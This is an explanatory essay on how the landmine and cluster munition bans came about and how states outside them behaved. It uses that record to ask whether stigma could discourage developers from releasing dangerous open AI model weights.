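# Stigma against landmines and cluster munitions: its effect on states outside the treaties, and whether it could restrain the release of dangerous AI weights

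## The two treaties and the states outside them

The Ottawa Treaty of 1997, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, bans anti-personnel landmines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans most weapons that scatter small bombs over an area. Campaign groups pressed for both treaties. Middle powers such as Canada, Norway and Austria, which lack great-power strength but can lead negotiations, concluded them without the largest military powers. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Campaigners expected the bans to restrain such states anyway by making the weapons disreputable everywhere. How far that happened matters for weapons policy and bears on whether similar pressure could discourage AI developers outside any agreement from publishing dangerously capable models.

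### The weapons

The Ottawa Treaty bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Soldiers usually place these mines by hand, but aircraft, rockets, artillery, drones and special vehicles can also scatter them, as Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) notes. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) also classes an improvised bomb as an anti-personnel mine if a person's presence or touch triggers it.

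The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, which are designed to be set off by vehicles. This holds even when a mine carries an anti-handling device, a mechanism that fires when somebody tampers with the mine or deliberately disturbs it. Such a device can kill a person, but the treaty's test is what the mine was designed to respond to.

Non-persistent mines destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. A self-destructing mine blows itself up, while a self-deactivating mine stops working when an essential part, such as its battery, permanently runs out. If these mechanisms work, the minefield should become safe without anyone clearing it. The Ottawa Treaty still bans any such mine that a person sets off, regardless of how long it stays active.

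A cluster munition is a weapon that carries many small explosive submunitions. Armed forces drop it from aircraft or fire it from the ground, and it typically opens in the air and scatters the submunitions over a wide area (Human Rights Watch 2026, summarizing that year's *Cluster Munition Monitor*). An attack on a populated place therefore hits civilians as well as combatants. Many submunitions also fail to explode on landing and remain where they fell, unstable and about as dangerous as mines.

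Landmines go on killing people because they stay armed after the army they were laid against has left, and a child can set one off as easily as a soldier can. Residents often do not know that the land is dangerous. Those who do know often walk or farm there anyway, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025*, because they have no other fields and no safer road to school. In Syria, civilians returned in large numbers after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, and casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, according to the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

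Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, the highest total since 2020. According to the Associated Press, about 84 percent were civilians, half of them children. The total includes other kinds of unexploded ordnance, so it overstates the toll of anti-personnel mines alone. For cluster munitions, Human Rights Watch reports at least 1,063 casualties in 2025 from attacks and duds combined, and expects the true number to be higher because many cases go unreported. Euronews' *At least 58 states and territories contaminated by landmines, UN says* (2026) indicates how widespread the problem is.

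### What the treaties forbid and require

The core bans in the two treaties are worded almost identically. Each member promises never under any circumstances to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer the weapon. Transfer covers moving the weapon into or out of the country as well as handing over ownership and control, so it includes gifts to allies as well as sales. The words "under any circumstances" rule out exceptions for military necessity, and neither treaty allows a state to join with reservations.

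A member must also not assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do what the treaty forbids. The scope of this clause is partly a matter of interpretation. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Treaty in Detail*, an undated guide, reports that the campaign and many states take it to rule out any support for another country's use of mines in joint operations. They also take it to mean that a member should not benefit directly from a minefield that someone else has laid. The clause matters a good deal for non-parties (states that have not joined the treaty in question), since many of them fight alongside members.

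Members must also destroy their stocks and clear contaminated land, on the timetables below. They must pass national laws with criminal penalties and report to the United Nations every year. Members able to do so must help others clear land and care for victims. Both treaties let a state keep a small number of the weapons for training in detection and clearance.

| | Ottawa Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
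| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 |
| In force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Deadline for destroying stocks | 4 years, no extension | 8 years, extensions of up to 4 years |
| Deadline for clearing land | 10 years, extensions of up to 10 years | 10 years, extensions of up to 5 years |
| Exemption for weapons that destroy or deactivate themselves | None | A narrow one |

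The ten-year period for clearing mines starts when the treaty takes effect for the state concerned. The Ottawa Treaty took effect for Lebanon, its newest member, on 1 November 2026, so Lebanon has until November 2036 to clear its mines. The latest *Landmine Monitor*, as cited in Libnanews' *Mines antipersonnel* (2026), estimates that Lebanon will have to work faster to meet that deadline.

Destruction of stocks has gone better than clearance. Ottawa members have destroyed over 53 million mines. All 41 members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions that had stocks have finished destroying them, a total of about 179 million submunitions, according to the convention's *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026).

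The exemption in the cluster convention needs spelling out, because it decides which modern weapons a member may keep. The treaty text, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), covers conventional munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It then leaves out a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
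- each of them weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The conditions concern design, and none sets a maximum failure rate. A shell with eighty small bomblets stays illegal for a member even if its manufacturer can show that nearly all of them explode on impact. Self-destruction counts towards an exemption under this convention, unlike under the Ottawa Treaty, but only in a weapon that carries a few heavy submunitions and aims each at one object. The convention also excludes munitions that release only flares, smoke or chaff, and those built solely for air defence. It does not apply to mines, so a canister that scatters anti-personnel mines falls under the Ottawa Treaty instead.

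Enforcement is weak. Members of the Ottawa Treaty can vote to send a fact-finding mission to a state under suspicion, but *Treaty in Detail* records that they had never used the formal procedure. The Monitor, the campaigns' own research project, carries out day-to-day scrutiny and publishes the annual *Landmine Monitor* and *Cluster Munition Monitor*. Its researchers work mostly from public information and do not claim to run an inspection regime. Much of what is known about the conduct of non-parties therefore comes from an organisation committed to the bans. Its explanations of why states behave as they do call for more care as a result, but this is no reason to distrust its counts of use and casualties.

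### Who has joined and who has not

Sources from the past year give different membership totals for the Ottawa Treaty because five states left and one joined. In December 2025, Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 members, five of which were withdrawing, and 31 states outside. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reported that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal that month, that Finland and Poland would follow early in 2026, and that all five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These withdrawals reduced membership to 161, and Lebanon's accession on 1 May 2026 raised it to 162. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Statement from the Convention President on Lebanon's Accession to Mine Ban Convention* (2026) confirms that figure and counts 35 states outside, including the five former members.

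The 162 include Ukraine, which is trying to suspend the treaty for the duration of the war. Landmine Monitor considers this unlawful.

Besides the United States, Russia and China, the states outside the Ottawa Treaty include India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Myanmar, Vietnam and both Koreas. Several of them face a hostile neighbour across a land border. Armenia, which is also outside the treaty, supported it at the 1997 signing conference but said it would join only if its neighbours did. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025) still lists that statement as Armenia's position, and neighbouring Azerbaijan has not joined either.

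The cluster convention is smaller. Human Rights Watch counts 112 parties and 12 signatories, which have signed but not ratified. Its figure of 124 "members" includes both. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the convention.

Eighteen non-parties still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to. The convention's *Draft Review Document* lists them as Brazil, China, Egypt, Greece, India, Iran, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan, Poland, Romania, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States, and notes Türkiye's objection that it has stopped production. Human Rights Watch found evidence of production in nine of the eighteen during its latest reporting period, and the United States was not among the nine.

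Membership of the two treaties only partly overlaps. Brazil, Greece, Romania, Türkiye and Ukraine belong to the Ottawa Treaty but not to the cluster convention. Laos, which suffers badly from old cluster munitions, belongs to the cluster convention but has not joined the Ottawa Treaty.

### How a ban could affect a state that never joined

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state consents. A state consents to the Ottawa Treaty by ratifying or acceding to it. In 2026, both the United States and Türkiye disclosed plans to transfer cluster munitions to Ukraine. None of the three states has joined the cluster convention, so none would violate it by carrying out these plans.

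The general laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, still apply to everybody. A treaty rule can also become customary law, which binds even states that haven't signed the treaty, if enough states follow it out of a sense of legal duty. The large military powers outside the two treaties do not accept that either ban is customary law.

Stigma is shared disapproval that damages an actor's reputation and relationships if it has, uses or sells something, whether or not the law forbids it. It could still influence a state outside the treaties in several ways.

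- A government that uses the weapon may lose standing with other governments and with the public abroad.
- Its own legislature may take up the cause and restrict exports, funds or use by national law, which does bind its armed forces.
- Allies that have joined the treaty may refuse to store the weapon, let it cross their territory or take part in operations that involve it.
- Companies that supply the weapon or its parts may decide that the contracts are not worth the damage to their name.
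- Banks and pension funds may sell their holdings in those companies and decline to lend to them.

The *Draft Review Document* restates the obligation of the cluster convention's members to discourage states outside it from using, producing or transferring cluster munitions.

Supporters of the bans believe that the stigma works. *Treaty in Detail* credits the Ottawa Treaty with "a powerful and near universal stigma" and claims that most non-parties have stopped using, producing and transferring mines in response to international pressure. The guide predates the withdrawals, since it lists the Marshall Islands, which ratified in March 2025, as not having ratified. But supporters have not changed their view since. *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, a June 2026 statement by the demining organisation Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), describes a norm and stigma that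 extend far beyond the treaty's members.

The phrase "in response to" is difficult to apply because a state that lays no mines may be at peace, may prefer an alternative, or may have stopped for reasons that predate the ban. *Treaty in Detail* itself notes that the United States had exported no anti-personnel mines since 1992, five years before the treaty. Abstention by a state with no use for the weapon is weak evidence of stigma. Better evidence comes from governments and companies that had the weapon and a reason to use or sell it but held back, especially if they left some record of why.

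### Open weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to input. A developer releases open weights when it publishes those numbers so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The developer can later take down its own copy, but it cannot recall other people's copies or force them to install a correction.

If a group of states agreed not to allow the release of weights above some level of danger, some capable developers would probably be working in countries that had stayed out, where the agreement would place no legal duty on them. The mine and cluster munition coalitions faced much the same problem with the United States, Russia and China. The conduct of outsiders since then is on record, for nearly thirty years in the case of mines, so the two bans are a natural precedent to examine. But a state that changes its mind about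 mines can destroy its stocks and slowly clear its land, as the treaties require of their members, whereas no government or company can delete every copy of a file that thousands of strangers have copied. For any given model, the pressure would therefore have to take effect before the developer published it.

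## The campaigns that led to the bans

Around 1990, most armies stocked anti-personnel mines as standard equipment, and few people outside the war zones thought much about them. By December 1997, 121 governments had signed a treaty banning them. Surgeons, deminers and aid workers started the campaign for a ban after years of treating the injured and clearing land while armies kept laying mines.

### Evidence from hospitals and minefields

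In 1989 and 1990 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that promotes the laws of war, studied the mine injuries treated at its hospitals on the Thai-Cambodian and Afghan-Pakistani borders. In the speech *Intervention by ICRC*, Stroun, a doctor who had worked for the ICRC in El Salvador, calls this study a turning point. Mine victims needed more operations, more blood and longer hospital stays than people with most other war wounds. Two ICRC surgeons, Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver, described the wounds of 754 patients and sorted them by whether the person had stepped on the mine, stood some way off when it exploded, or handled it. A later clinical paper, *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, calls their description an important basis of the campaign. Lawyers could also use it, because the laws of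 war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

Campaigners also wanted to know how common the injuries were. In March 1991 James Cobey, an orthopaedic surgeon and epidemiologist, travelled to Cambodia with investigators from human rights groups and the founder of a demining charity. He explains in *Our Work Isn't Finished Yet*, a Physicians for Human Rights interview, that he counted injuries in about two years of surgical logbooks, then scaled up the count using the number of hospitals and the size of the population. He estimated that there was one mine injury for every 236 Cambodians. The method was rough, and it missed everyone who died before reaching a hospital.

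Global figures rested on less. At the launch of a media campaign in November 1995, the ICRC's president said that mines killed or crippled three people every hour, according to the ICRC (1995). That comes to about 26,000 a year. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, spoke in 1997 of a hundred million mines in the ground, in a speech published by the Privy Council Office. Nobody had counted them, and in 1998 the US State Department cut its own estimate to between 60 and 70 million.

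Jody Williams (1997), in *A Global Ban on Landmines*, recalled that the people clearing mines and fitting artificial limbs soon saw that they could not keep up unless the weapon itself was eliminated. She became coordinator of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations formally launched in October 1992. *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, a profile on the Nobel Prize website, lists them as Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. They asked for a complete ban and more money for clearance and for victims.

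The campaign had no central office, which Williams (1999) describes in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* as a deliberate choice. Members agreed on plans at regular meetings, and each organisation then lobbied its own government in whatever way suited local politics. They communicated mainly by fax and telephone until email took over in 1996. News travelled fast enough that campaigners often knew of a government's change of policy before other governments did, which gave diplomats a reason to talk to them. By 1999 the coalition had more than 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries.

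Survivors spoke for the campaign in person. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, travelled the world in his wheelchair to meet officials and accepted the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf. Ken Rutherford, an American aid worker injured in Somalia, co-founded a survivors' network and accompanied Diana, Princess of Wales, to Bosnia in August 1997. She died later that month, the day before the final treaty negotiations opened. Survivors and their allies also influenced the treaty's text. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), an account by two members of the ICRC's delegation, traces the provision on helping victims back into work and social life to a proposal from the campaign.

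### The failure of the consensus talks

Governments already had a forum for such weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with a protocol restricting the use of mines. Its members met in 1995 and 1996 to strengthen the protocol, but they worked by consensus, so any single state could block a proposal.

Nearly half of the 51 states taking part favoured a total ban, according to *Mine ban a fight of "human compassion"*, a commentary by Sandoz, the ICRC's director of law. The revised protocol imposed only minimal restrictions. After a delay of eleven or twelve years, all anti-personnel mines would have to be detectable, and mines scattered outside marked fields would have to destroy themselves within thirty days. Armies could still lay long-lived mines by hand inside marked fields. The protocol also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed"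 to be set off by a person. Maslen and Herby note that the ICRC feared a government would keep an obvious anti-personnel mine by claiming it had another primary purpose.

These talks placed the burden of proof on the opponents of mines. To obtain a ban on legal grounds, they had to show that the weapon was unlawful in itself, while a defence ministry could just assert that it needed mines. To test that assertion, the ICRC commissioned a retired brigadier to examine how armies had actually used mines since the Second World War, because no other study of the question was publicly available. The study found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. At best, they had marginal tactical value under demanding conditions. According to Stroun, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries endorsed the conclusion. Deciding the outcome of a war is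 a severe test that many weapons soldiers value would fail, but ministries that disagreed with the study now had to produce an argument of their own.

### Fourteen months to a treaty

As the Geneva talks wound down, campaigners invited the governments that favoured a ban to meet separately. Williams remembers the first meeting as tentative, because some activists suspected governments would take over the process to weaken it. When the CCW conference closed on 3 May 1996, Canada offered to host a strategy meeting of pro-ban states that autumn.

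The meeting took place in Ottawa in October, with about fifty states as full participants and another two dozen observing. They could not agree on a date for a ban, and the United States opposed setting one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada to Sponsor Global Ban on Land Mines by 2000*. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, then used his closing speech to invite every government, without warning the delegates, to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 and sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Williams writes that even the states sincerely in favour of a ban were horrified. But they had just endorsed a declaration supporting a ban, and would have found it hard to justify refusing to sign the treaty.

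Austria circulated a draft within weeks. In December the United Nations General Assembly voted 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban. Voting in favour committed states to nothing, and the organisers set a stricter test for voting in the negotiations. In June 1997, 97 states meeting in Brussels signed a declaration that committed them to a comprehensive ban. Maslen and Herby explain that only states that had formally supported this declaration could vote at the final conference, which opened in Oslo on 1 September. All others attended as observers. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could decide.

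The United States announced in August that it would take part in full. Its negotiators sought several changes:

- a nine-year transition period in which to phase out its mines, as Garamone (1997) reported for the US defence department;
- an exception for the Korean peninsula, where mines formed part of the defence against a North Korean invasion;
- permission to keep systems that scatter anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines to protect them;
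- a right to leave the treaty if attacked.

The anti-tank request depended on the definition of an anti-handling device, which the treaty allows on anti-vehicle mines. The American systems placed small, separate munitions around the anti-tank mine. The White House's *Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions* (1997) described these munitions as anti-handling devices, and US negotiators proposed extending the definition to devices "near" the mine. Others replied that a passer-by would set these off like any other anti-personnel mine, and nobody could specify what distance counted as "near". One negotiator compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow", according to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), a report from the talks.

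Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of the American demands, but the African states, about a third of those taking full part, refused. Several of them had large minefields, and together they had enough votes to deny any concession a two-thirds majority. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, never had to call a vote. Chrétien telephoned President Bill Clinton late one night to explore dropping every American demand except the long delay, but the campaign and the firmest governments denounced that too. The United States withdrew its proposals. On 17 September Clinton announced that he would not sign, and 89 countries adopted the text without the United States, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* reported.

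The majority made some compromises among themselves. A member may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months run out, it remains bound until the war ends. Mexico had argued for a rule of this kind because a state would be most tempted to leave during a war, when the ban mattered most.

### The objection that the ban would be empty

Clinton made the main objection in his own announcement, *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (Clinton, 1997). He argued that the problem would last until the producers stopped making, selling and using mines, and that the major producers had not been in Oslo. He wanted to start with an export ban negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, the UN forum in Geneva, where those producers had seats. On this view, a treaty among willing states would disarm countries that were causing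 little of the harm without changing what the others did.

The ICRC told the governments drafting the treaty that no major agreement in the laws of war had begun with every state taking part. Some states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas, and two great powers voted in 1899 against banning dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, but most states had kept to both rules. *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* (Rutherford 1999), by the survivor and campaigner mentioned above, draws the same parallel with the bans of 1899. Gas is an awkward precedent, though, because armies in the Second World War also avoided using it for fear of retaliation in kind, which a state laying mines along its own border does not fear.

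A second answer was that concessions to Washington would win over only one country and make the ban less clear. Delegates in Oslo told Velin that China and Russia would refuse any clear ban for the foreseeable future. The CCW remained available for restrictions that all the big producers might accept. Campaigners nevertheless opposed a separate treaty on exports. *The roles of NGOs* (1999), an essay published by the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes their view that governments would never come to see mines as unacceptable with "a menu of options to choose from".

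The campaigners' larger hope was that a clear rule would influence states outside the treaties over time. Human Rights Watch still argued this in 2017, when it predicted that states rejecting the new nuclear ban treaty would end up with a weapon too stigmatised to defend, as with mines and cluster munitions. But at a meeting in Georgia, generals from the region told Cobey that the United States had the best army in the world, and that if it would not sign, neither would they. A great power that stays out of a treaty can therefore give other states an excuse to do the same. The only real test of these two expectations is how non-parties later behaved, and that record is mixed.

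### Price's account of how minds changed

Richard Price, a political scientist, published the best-known explanation of the campaign in a 1998 article, *Reversing the Gun Sights*. He pointed out that theories that treat states as pursuing fixed security interests would not predict that dozens of them would quickly give up a cheap weapon their armies already had. Price argued that campaigners had changed what governments saw as their interests, and he described four ways they did it.

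Mine injuries had mostly happened one at a time, in poor and remote places, and armies saw them as a side effect of past wars. The campaigners publicised the harm, using statistics such as Cobey's to present the separate accidents as one crisis with a common cause.

They also built networks across borders and inside governments. Australia, Canada, Austria and the Netherlands each had a campaigner on their official delegation in Oslo, and Velin reports that some of these campaigners negotiated for their governments.

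Price calls the third method grafting. Campaigners attached the new demand to accepted rules, chiefly the duty to spare civilians and the long-standing revulsion against chemical weapons. A government that condemned gas for killing indiscriminately then had to explain why mines were different. In his speech at the signing, Chrétien used the phrase "extermination in slow motion" and grouped mines with indiscriminate weapons such as gas. The treaty's preamble does the same in legal language. Britain and the United States tried and failed to keep it from suggesting that mines are indiscriminate by nature.

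Finally, campaigners demanded reasons. Before the campaign, whoever wanted to restrict a weapon had to make the case. Afterwards, a government that wanted to keep mines had to say in public what they were for and why nothing else would do. Price likened this to the questioning of Socrates. Clinton's press conference is a good example of it in action. He refused to sign, but he spent most of the speech defending himself, promised to replace mines everywhere outside Korea by 2003 and in Korea by 2006, and then had to answer a reporter who asked whether it pained him to be in the company of Russia, China, Iran and Iraq. (The Bush administration dropped that timetable in 2004.)

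Price held that once enough states had committed themselves, others imitated them because joining had become part of being a respectable member of international society. This fits the jump from about fifty declared supporters in October 1996 to 121 signatures fourteen months later. It also suggests that some of the late signatures meant little. Many signatories had few or no mines to give up. Better evidence for Price comes from Italy, which had been one of the largest exporters, and from Britain and France, which had stocks and armies that wanted to keep them. His article appeared too early to show whether such commitments would hold under threat, or whether governments that had heard the arguments and rejected them would behave any differently.

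### Checking compliance without inspectors

The negotiators argued at length about how to detect violations. Germany wanted detailed verification, like that in arms control treaties. Mexico and others saw the ban as a humanitarian rule that should not wait for an inspection system, and Norway, Sweden and Switzerland warned that heavy procedures might deter states from joining. The ICRC agreed with them. The final treaty relies on annual self-reports by members and a fact-finding procedure that campaign groups cannot trigger.

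In June 1998 the campaign agreed to create its own monitoring system, which became the Monitor, run at first by Human Rights Watch, Handicap International, Norwegian People's Aid and campaign groups in Kenya and Canada. According to Landmine Monitor (1999), the organisers awarded research grants in late October. More than eighty researchers, most of them living in the countries they covered, collected public information on mine use, production, trade, stocks, clearance and victims. They delivered their reports by 1 March, and a small team at Human Rights Watch edited them. Delegates received the 1,100-page result at the treaty members' first meeting, in Mozambique in May. A year later the research network had 115 organisations and individuals in 95 countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2000).

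Each edition of Landmine Monitor comes out shortly before the members' annual meeting, so each government's account of its own conduct can be compared there with an independent one. In a statement that Landmine Monitor printed when the project began, Austria predicted that governments and the press would check official claims against the findings. The researchers also ask governments for clarification and print corrections. They cover every country, including those that never joined the treaty and so are not required to report under it.

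The first edition of Landmine Monitor showed that the campaign would criticise governments that had signed the treaty. It reported that Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal had apparently used anti-personnel mines in 1998, after signing. None of them was yet a full party, but a signatory is expected not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

New mⁱne-laying tends to be discovered because people step on the mines, deminers dig them up and soldiers film themselves laying them. For the contents of guarded depots, the researchers depend largely on what states declare. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor also says in its description of its work that it keeps its researchers out of active war zones. Its information on a current war is therefore least complete where the fighting is heaviest.

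### Why cluster munitions took another decade

The founders of the landmine campaign knew that unexploded submunitions injure people in much the same way as mines, but they deliberately left submunitions out of the campaign. *The roles of NGOs* defends that choice because the campaign's strength lay in having a single issue, though it adds that NATO's cluster bombing of Kosovo in 1999 made the omission hard to ignore.

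The case against cluster munitions was also harder to argue. Mines are designed to wait for a victim, but submunitions are left lying in a field because they malfunctioned, so governments could treat the danger as an engineering problem and promise better fuses. Their air forces and artillery used cluster munitions to hit spread-out targets such as armoured columns and airfields, and valued them more than armies valued mines. In 2003 the members of the CCW agreed on a protocol about clearing unexploded weapons after a war, which placed no limit on cluster munitions. Campaign groups founded the Cluster Munition Coalition the same month, but few governments then supported a ban.

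Israel's war with Hezbollah in July and August 2006 changed that. Israeli forces fired cluster munitions containing as many as four million submunitions into southern Lebanon. The UN's humanitarian chief, Jan Egeland, said that 90 percent of the strikes came in the last three days, when a ceasefire was in sight. UN deminers estimated that up to a million submunitions had failed to explode, and families returning home found them in gardens, orchards and houses.

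Some of these weapons were supposedly safe. The M85, a small submunition fired from artillery, has a mechanism meant to destroy it if the main fuse fails, and its users cited test failure rates of around one percent. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern, Norwegian People's Aid, 2007) examined strike sites in southern Lebanon and put the rate there at about ten percent. Unlike combat, tests take place on chosen ground with munitions in good condition. The study discredited the best available evidence that engineering had solved the problem, though it did not prove that every self-destruct mechanism would do as badly.

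In November 2006 the CCW's members again failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions. Norway immediately announced that it would hold its own, and in Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". The Oslo Process closely copied the Ottawa Process. It set a deadline, relied on a core group of supportive states, let campaigners attend the talks, and admitted only governments that accepted the goal.

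The phrase about unacceptable harm was ambiguous. It could mean that all cluster munitions cause such harm, or that governments should list the bad ones and keep the rest. The organisers settled the question with a draft that defined cluster munitions broadly, banned them all, and left a blank space for exceptions, as John Borrie, a researcher who followed the talks, recounts in *Unacceptable Harm* (2009). A state that wanted to keep a weapon had to propose wording for the blank and persuade the others that the weapon did not cause the harm seen in Lebanon. Price had described campaigners publicly demanding reasons from governments, and that demand was now part of the negotiating text.

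Most proposed exemptions failed, including one for weapons below a set failure rate and one for any weapon with a self-destruct mechanism. Either would have allowed the M85, the first because of its test results. France, Germany and Sweden did secure a narrow exemption for weapons that carry a few heavy, target-seeking submunitions. These had seen very little combat and had no field record comparable to the one that discredited the M85, so the exemption rests on their design and the small number released.

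### Britain's reversal and the clause on joint operations

Britain had more at stake than most participants. It had used cluster munitions in Kosovo and Iraq, and it began the process by distinguishing "dumb" types from "smart" ones. In March 2007 it withdrew two older types but kept the M85 and a helicopter rocket that carried nine submunitions. It was still defending both when the final conference opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008. That day a group of retired British commanders published a call for a ban in *The Times*. On 28 May Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions, which deprived other hesitant governments of their most important ally at the conference. Two days later 107 states adopted the convention.

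Persuasion only partly explains Britain's change of position. The Lebanon evidence clearly hurt the British case, but Britain also won a concession it badly wanted on joint military operations. Britain, Canada, Germany, Australia and Japan all operated alongside American forces, which had no intention of giving up cluster munitions. American officials had warned that a strict ban on assistance could expose allied soldiers to prosecution for taking part in joint missions.

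The Ottawa Treaty left this problem to interpretation. When Canada ratified it, it declared that merely taking part in a UN operation with a non-party that used mines would not count as assistance, as Maslen and Herby record. Article 21 of the cluster convention addresses the problem explicitly, allowing members to take part in military cooperation and operations with non-parties that might do things the convention forbids to members. A member still may not develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, itself stockpile, transfer or use them, or expressly request their use where the choice of munition is exclusively its own.

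Under the convention, a British officer under fire may ask an American squadron for an air strike, even if the Americans then choose to drop cluster bombs. But the officer would break the convention by asking for cluster bombs if the choice of munition were the officer's alone.

Campaigners disliked the clause and have argued that the general ban on assistance still applies during joint operations. Some governments read the clause more broadly. Canada's 2014 law lets a Canadian commander in a combined operation direct or authorise activities that may involve an ally's use of cluster munitions, and Norway and the ICRC both criticised the bill while parliament was considering it. But without such a clause, the convention would probably have lost several of America's closest allies, the members best placed to put pressure on Washington.

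The same article requires those allies to apply the pressure. Each member must tell the non-parties it works with about its own obligations, promote the convention's norms and make its best efforts to discourage those states from using cluster munitions. The text sets no standard for judging whether a member has made its best efforts.

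## How states outside the treaties behaved

Fewer governments outside the Ottawa Treaty lay anti-personnel mines today than around 2000, and hardly any admit to selling them. Cluster munition use fell for a few years after the 2008 ban, then returned with each new war. The record on both weapons has worsened since about 2022, even excluding Russia, Ukraine and the United States.

Nearly all the figures come from the Monitor, and its counts need careful reading. It counts a government as a user whether that government mines half a country or one stretch of border. A country stays on its list of producers until it promises to stop, even if its factories have been idle for years. Evidence on closed states often comes from their opponents, and much of the information on North Korean minelaying comes from South Korea's military. However, the researchers leave out allegations they cannot confirm,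 as they did in 2026 with alleged Israeli, Pakistani and American use of cluster munitions, so it is hard to accuse them of inflating the totals. According to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026), a UN human rights report of June 2026 gives the same general picture of persistent mine use and stockpiles in the millions.

The table compares the latest counts with those in earlier editions. It covers the whole world, including the three countries set aside above.

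| | Before or soon after the ban | Low point | Latest count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments laying anti-personnel mines | A dozen or so around 2000 | 1 (Myanmar) | 5 |
| Countries making mines or keeping the option | More than 50 | 11 | 12 |
| Mines in the stocks of non-parties | About 160 million | Under 50 million | Millions |
| Governments using cluster munitions | About 20 since 1945 | Attacks in one country (Yemen), 2009–2010 | 5, plus an unidentified user in Mali |
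| Countries making cluster munitions or keeping the option | 34 | 16 | 18 |

### Anti-personnel mines

As many as 40 countries have stopped making anti-personnel mines, and 36 of them belonged to the treaty in 2025, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The other four were Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. Egypt says it stopped in 1988 and Israel says it stopped in the early 1980s, before the campaign existed, so the ban cannot have caused either decision. Twelve countries were still on the campaign's list of producers in 2025, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing mines that year. China and Pakistan were listed because they had not ruled out production.

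India is investing in landmines. In August 2020 it announced that it would make more at home and stop importing them. At the end of 2021 its army reportedly received the first of 700,000 new Nipun mines, which replace an older blast mine copied from an American design. India is reportedly developing at least two other types. Procurement records from 2016 to 2023 list tenders for components of three older types, though researchers found no sign of further orders in late 2024 and early 2025.

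South Korea is developing an anti-personnel mine after seeming to move away from producing them. Its industry made about 10,000 self-destructing mines in 2007 and another 4,000 in 2011, and the defence ministry confirmed that no company made any from 2020 to 2023. In October 2024, Korea Defense Industry, a company that opened in 2020, exhibited an artillery-delivered anti-personnel mine at an arms fair. The state procurement agency's budget lists this mine as in exploratory development, with mass production planned for 2030 or 2031. Campaigners asked the ministry about production again in 2025, but officials did not reply.

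Much of the reported fall in stockpiles may reflect changes in counting rather than the destruction of mines. Researchers once estimated that China had 110 million anti-personnel mines, but in 2014 Chinese officials told the Monitor that they held fewer than five million. China did destroy some old mines, but outsiders do not know how many it had to begin with, or whether it counts a canister of scatterable mines as a single item. Estimates for Pakistan, at about six million, and India, at four to five million, have hardly changed since 1999.

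Among states outside the treaties, restraint has been broadest on landmine exports. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea announced limits or moratoria between 1994 and 1997, although China's covered only mines that did not meet the revised CCW protocol. Human Rights Watch, introducing the 2024 edition of Landmine Monitor, credited the treaty with a "virtual end to transfers". Most of these governments acted before there was a treaty to sign, which suggests that the campaign deserves some of that credit. They also gave up very little, because a simple mine sells for a few dollars. Iran has been the main exception. It claimed to have stopped exporting in 1997 but was advertising fragmentation mines to foreign buyers in 2025.

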